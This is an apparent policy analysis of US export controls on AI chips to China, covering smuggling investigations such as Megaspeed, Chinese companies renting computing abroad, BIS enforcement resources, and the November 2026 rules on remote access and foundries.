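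On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce new US restrictions because they had no proper records of who was buying chips in the country. He had asked Washington for the importers' names (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, a deputy minister had promised to review past shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). The review is likely to achieve little without the names. The government is also considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and the chips they use (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

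Malaysia has a lot of money at stake. It has approved 117 data centre projects and planned to notify them of the US requirements once Washington set these out officially, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) points out that some projects depend on Chinese demand. In *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, Teoh (2026) reports banking executives as saying that about half of the financing deals for new projects had stalled. Malaysia therefore has a strong reason to convince Washington that chips are not being smuggled to China, but also a reason not to drive away Chinese customers who rent computing lawfully.

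### Megaspeed

Estimates of smuggling depend heavily on what happened to the servers bought by Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company on Epoch AI's list. C4ADS cites reports by Bloomberg and The New York Times that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia.

Both governments published accounts of their investigations in November 2026. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce had opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

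On 24 June 2025, BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore to check on the chips, and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore's police questioned her the same day and impounded her passport. They had been investigating Megaspeed since February over possible false declarations about servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of American interest in the company from the visit, although the US inquiry had begun the year before. After the visit, the Justice Department took the lead in what became a criminal investigation.

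Singapore's police knew that companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. To find out whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, they needed records from other countries. They say that Super Micro gave them only limited cooperation, and that they have asked US officials several times since July 2025 for help getting the company's information, with little result. The American statement does not mention these requests.

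In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that there was not enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The decision did not clear Megaspeed, which is still under investigation along with six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

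Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and that it was working with customs to find out whether the companies had re-exported any of their chips (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). Megaspeed was not on the US trade blacklist on 10 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*, 2026). Washington later added Speedmatrix to the list, and the data centre company DayOne then cut ties with it (Malaysiakini, *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, 2026).

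None of these official statements says that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The American statement refers to "potential export control violations" and to criminal conduct "that may have occurred". Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

#### Anonymous claims and the inquiry in Congress

The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news organisations reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with Alice Huang. He resigned on 12 November and returned later that month. The New York Times and others also reported that US officials suspected her of spying for China. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that the agency could not verify the allegations. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that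 she was probably not a trained spy but someone who had shared information with Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy, and Singapore says that it did not investigate her for espionage. Even if the allegations are true, they are weak evidence about where Megaspeed's servers went.

Another unnamed source, a Commerce official, told Reuters that in August 2025 Nvidia approached Commerce employees working on the Megaspeed case and asked to meet one of them. According to the official, Nvidia told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS, had said it could communicate with them. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 November to ask whether the department had let Nvidia interfere. They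 asked for answers by 1 December. BIS replied that it conducts enforcement "strictly by the book", and Nvidia said that it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance.

A supplier has legitimate reasons to talk to investigators, especially when they have asked for its sales records. Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed two months before the reported approach. So far there is no public evidence that the contacts affected the investigation, though the committee Democrats have asked for documents that might show whether they did.

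Jensen Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and appeared publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He told senators he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his prepared statement, he said Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to any company that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). His admission confirms that smuggling happens, as the guilty pleas had already established, but does not show how much. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised more hearings (The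 Business Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang heads to Congress*, 2026).

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing by listing smuggling, intermediaries in other countries and "remote access workarounds" as ways to evade or violate the controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Scott also cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Smuggling and remote access can both help a Chinese company train a model, but they are legally different, and Megaspeed's business could have involved either.

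A cloud company can buy Nvidia servers, install them in Malaysia and rent them to customers in China. This has generally been lawful as long as the servers stay in Malaysia, but shipping them to China without a licence breaks US export controls. Import records look the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports whether it smuggled any servers. To check, an inspector would have to find the servers and confirm that they are not replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

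The owner's identity also matters because the controls cover companies headquartered in China wherever they buy. A concealed Chinese parent could therefore make a purchase unlawful even if the servers never left Malaysia. C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a complicated set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Prosecutors have so far charged nobody at Megaspeed. If they prove that it was a Chinese-controlled cloud company that bought chips abroad and sent some of them to China, the case would closely match the scenario Allen described in October 2022.

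The evidence that Chinese companies rent chips abroad is much firmer. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, collects several examples:

| Chinese company | Location | What it used or arranged to use |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips, for financial and scientific AI |
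| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200 chips, in a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Southeast Asia | Nvidia chips used to train their latest language models |

Tencent's deal alone covers more than four times as many chips as Epoch AI attributes to the 2025 Los Angeles case, the Tampa case and Hao Global combined, and the B200 is more powerful than the H100. INF Tech's arrangement is smaller. Tan judges that its 2,300 Blackwells are enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the computing capacity under construction in Southeast Asia, on contracts of five to seven years.

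Renting was lawful because the controls apply to the export of chips. When a data centre in Indonesia runs a calculation for a customer in Shanghai, the chip stays in Indonesia. BIS could have made export licences conditional on foreign data centres refusing Chinese customers, but it had not done so. That power would have been of limited use for chips sent to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore while those shipments needed no licence. BIS would find it even harder to regulate data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to a company there is not an export. Tan called the rentals "perfectly legal" in both places in May 2026, before the new US restrictions of November.

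Tan suggests that Washington may have left the gap open deliberately. Renting keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, may let US intelligence agencies see their work, and gives the government a threat it can use later. But it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip while letting the same customer use it over the internet. A restriction on renting would still be hard to enforce, because Chinese companies could rent through anonymous shell companies or split a large training run among several data centres.

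Prosecutors cannot charge anyone over a lawful rental, so the lack of criminal cases reveals almost nothing about how common renting is. Companies have less reason to hide a legal contract than an illegal shipment, so in one respect the evidence is better than for smuggling. There is still no reliable count of the chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. When Reinsch and Putnam of CSIS wrote about renting in 2023, their example was iFlytek's use of A100s. Within three years, Tencent had arranged to use 15,000 chips two generations newer.

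## How enforcement and the rules changed

In his March 2025 CSIS report, Allen argued that BIS was too small to enforce the controls it wrote. It had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police exports of hundreds of technologies to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted servers worth more than twice BIS's budget in a few weeks of 2025. Allen wanted more money, more enforcement agents, better data analysis and help from US intelligence agencies, which had worked closely on export controls during the Cold War.

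Allen warned that the Trump administration's spending cuts could make matters worse. On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi had disbanded the Justice Department's Corporate Enforcement Unit, which prosecuted companies for evading sanctions and export controls. Bondi did not explain in her memo who would take over the work, and Allen thought the government might have lost the capacity to do it.

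### Enforcement after the warning

In the spending law for fiscal year 2026, Congress gave BIS about $235 million, roughly a fifth more than the figure Allen had criticised. That is still small for an agency that oversees trillions of dollars of trade.

The Justice Department also kept prosecuting companies. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a large American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. But those sales had ended years earlier, so the case is weak evidence of the department's ability to start new investigations without the unit. Hao Global's guilty plea is more recent, but the company was a small front, and the unit was meant to pursue corporate wrongdoing more broadly.

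The rise in prosecutions since August 2025 is only partial evidence against Allen's warning. Investigators could still build complicated cases, and in Tampa and Houston they stopped some chips from leaving the country. But Allen forecast that China could reasonably expect its smuggling to succeed as long as BIS lacked resources. If smuggling grows faster than enforcement, more chips can get through even as prosecutions increase. The first three cases came in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 280,000 chips reached China illegally that year.

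### Rules from December 2024 to May 2026

Allen thought the worst policy would be strict rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement, because the United States would face most of the drawbacks of export controls without slowing China much. Since then, the US government has tightened some rules and suspended or abandoned others.

| Date | Measure | Leak it addressed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
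| December 2024 | Ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China | Foreign parts for Chinese AI chips | Huawei had already stockpiled |
| January 2025 | Foundry Rule | Shell companies ordering chips from foreign factories | BIS tightened it in November 2026 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Diversion through third countries | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List | BIS suspended it after about six weeks |
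| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for H200 sales to China | None directly; it created a legal supply | Sales depend on licences and a volume cap |
| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned buyers abroad | Purchases by overseas subsidiaries | BIS confirmed a requirement dating from 2023 |

The first measure, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), came too late to deprive Huawei of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Bloomberg had reported the planned ban in August 2024, four months before it took effect. Industry sources told Allen that Huawei used the time to buy enough memory for at least a year's production. Most of it came from Samsung, possibly through shell companies. Allen called the delay an "egregious failure". The purchases were apparently legal when Huawei made them, so better enforcement would not have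 prevented them.

The AI Diffusion Rule, set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was much broader. It extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes exceptions for 18 allied countries, small orders and approved data centres. Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce it, after protests from industry and foreign governments.

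Most of the smuggling schemes in the criminal cases began before May 2025, so the decision did not cause them. But it left shipments to Malaysia and Singapore free of a licence requirement for another 18 months. It also created doubt about the requirement, in place since November 2023, for a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the industry no longer knew whether this requirement applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it did. The delay mattered because this requirement blocks the first step in Allen's October 2022 scenario, the purchase of extra chips abroad.

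#### Affiliates of listed companies

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. Allen had complained in 2022 that evaders could change shell companies faster than BIS could list them. The rule would have removed some of that advantage by covering new subsidiaries automatically. It would have done less against front companies owned on paper by private individuals with no visible link to a listed company.

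BIS suspended the rule soon after it took effect, for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China. The two governments could therefore now bargain over a gap in enforcement, a problem that Allen's warnings about staff and money did not cover.

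#### Legal sales to China

Washington also changed its mind about which chips China could buy openly. It required licences for the weaker H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant them. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for the much stronger H200 case by case. Among the conditions in the Federal Register are these:

- shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States;
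- exports to China must not take factory capacity away from American customers;
- shipments must go through testing in the United States before export;
- the Chinese buyer must check its own users, to stop unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely.

Legal H200 sales may reduce smuggling, much as legal sales of the A800 and H800 seem to have done in 2023. If Nvidia sold 600,000 H200s to American customers, the cap would allow up to 300,000 to go to China, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled in 2025. But buyers who want Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would still have a reason to smuggle. Smugglers were already moving those chips by early 2025, and the Taiwanese indictment concerns B300s, which are more advanced still.

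### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026, as President Trump prepared to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, BIS released its broadest change to the export controls since the AI Diffusion Rule. The change followed news coverage alleging that the Commerce Department had knowingly ignored chip smuggling, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). BIS normally writes the export controls, but in its press release, BIS (2026) attributes this change to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The press release doesn't show whether the White House had lost confidence in BIS or other departments wanted more control over the policy.

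BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Its main controls on chip exports work as follows:

1. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Commerce can add other countries.
2. They do not need this licence if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States. The exporter must report these transactions.
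3. For a data centre anywhere abroad, exporters need a licence if they know that it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
4. A data centre that starts serving such customers later needs a licence too. One that already did so before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
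5. The data-centre control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

#### The five countries

The first control addresses the false paperwork in the criminal cases. A dealer who declares Malaysia as the destination must now apply for a licence, and BIS can check the buyer before the chips leave. Licensing should also produce better records of who imports chips, which Malaysia's trade minister says the country lacks.

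Smugglers could exploit the exception for American companies. ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor, Hao Global and EarthMade Computer, the alleged or admitted fronts in four of the six cases, were all based in the United States. A similar company might claim the exception for an overseas branch, although the required reports would give BIS a record. Smugglers might also move to countries outside the five, such as India, where C4ADS traced some shipments. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements.

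#### How much computing needs a licence

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

- TPP of one H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H100s needed to reach the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

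That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. At roughly $280,000 a server, the price in Greg Lui's case, they would cost about $27 million.

The large rentals that Tan described are well above this threshold. Even if each Blackwell chip were no faster than an H100, INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia would be three times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 chips from a Japanese provider would be almost 20 times. The control on data centres also applies in Japan, although it is not one of the five countries.

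A Chinese company could still do useful work below the threshold. According to Allen's report, DeepSeek used 2,788,000 H800 chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model. A data centre with 758 H100s could supply that many in about five months. That figure excludes DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and V3 dates from December 2024. The threshold therefore seriously hinders training the largest new models, but it hinders adapting or running existing models much less.

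BIS counts "linked data centres" together to stop companies from dividing a large rental among several sites. These centres share work and data over a network as a single system. A Chinese company that rents modest amounts from several unrelated providers under different names may be harder to catch.

#### Controlling the chip or the service

The control applies to exports and transfers of chips, not directly to computing as a service. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover computing power provided over the cloud. The new rule keeps that position but narrows it considerably. In practice, BIS now uses the chip's licence to limit whom the data centre may serve. This resembles the customer-based licence that Reinsch and Putnam favoured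 in 2023, with a minimum size added.

A Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States appears to remain outside the new control. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would address remote access more directly by extending the underlying export-control law to cover it. That would give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating the service.

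The rule also gives BIS much more to check. Customers can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, so the exemption for recommender systems depends on what they run. Data centres and exporters must also investigate who ultimately owns each customer. If BIS lacked the staff to track server shipments in 2025, it will probably struggle to monitor how the servers are used.

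### Objections from industry

The most serious legal dispute is over data centres that served Chinese customers before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of those arrangements "significant but contestable". If the arrangements were unlawful, operators could be penalised for business they had thought was allowed.

Operators have a good argument, because BIS had said twice that cloud access was outside its rules. In May 2026, BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that its new guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But that assurance covered only operators who were otherwise following the rules, and it lasted only until further notice. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of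 the existing licence requirement for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies. That may justify the new policy, but calling it an extension suggests that the earlier requirement did not cover every rental.

On the practical side, Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked centres as key issues for companies to raise before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. An operator with several sites may have to separate the computing it sells to Chinese customers from the rest. 박 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that tighter US rules would reduce demand for AI computing at both existing and new data centres in Southeast Asia. Ong expected Malaysia to suffer most. But the rule is meant to reduce Chinese demand, so a fall would be a consequence of the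 policy working as well as a reason to object to it.

### Huawei, TSMC and the Foundry Rule

Chinese companies can also get advanced chips by designing their own and having a foreign manufacturer, or foundry, make them. The most important foundry is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production in 2020. According to Allen's March 2025 report, Huawei evaded the restriction by ordering through shell companies. Government officials told him that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of Huawei's AI chips, and that Huawei now had them all.

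If the officials were right, this leak was comparable in size to smuggling. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million dies could make 1 million chips. About a quarter fail when manufacturers combine the dies with memory, which leaves 750,000. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance when running a trained model. On that measure, the dies were equivalent to about 450,000 H100s, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled through 2025. The 910C is much less attractive for training, so this comparison overstates how useful Huawei's chips are.

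BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Rule. It presumes that any logic chip made with a modern process (16 or 14 nanometres, or smaller) is a restricted AI chip. The foundry must then get a licence unless it can overcome the presumption. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes three ways to do so:

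- the chip's designer is one that the US government has approved or authorised;
- the foundry itself verifies that the chip is below the limit, normally 30 billion transistors;
- an approved packaging company, which assembles the finished chip, verifies that it is below the limit.

Allen thought the rule would "likely" make it impossible for Chinese companies to have TSMC make chips above the export-control thresholds, even through complicated networks of shell companies. Foundries now had to assume a chip was restricted, whereas before they could accept a plausible customer unless something looked wrong. Allen saw two remaining risks, that an approved designer might secretly order chips for Huawei and that Huawei might try other foundries, such as Samsung or Intel.

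The November 2026 rule removed the second and third options for designers that are in China, in certain other restricted countries or in one of the five countries that now need licences, and for designers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in any of these places. Such a designer must now have US approval or authorisation, or the foundry must get a licence. BIS says the change gives the US government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. A more specific concern is that a Chinese-owned front company in Southeast Asia could split an AI processor into smaller chips, each below the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. Combining several pieces of silicon into one processor is an established technique, and the 910C contains two dies.

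BIS's summary of the change gives no example of a company that had done this, so the change doesn't show that the Foundry Rule had failed. It does suggest that officials no longer trusted a transistor count to reveal what a chip was for. Allen's forecast was about chips above the thresholds, while this method uses chips below them. He had worried about dishonest designers on the approved list, but designers who had never been on it could use the route BIS closed. Smaller legitimate designers had reportedly relied on that route too.
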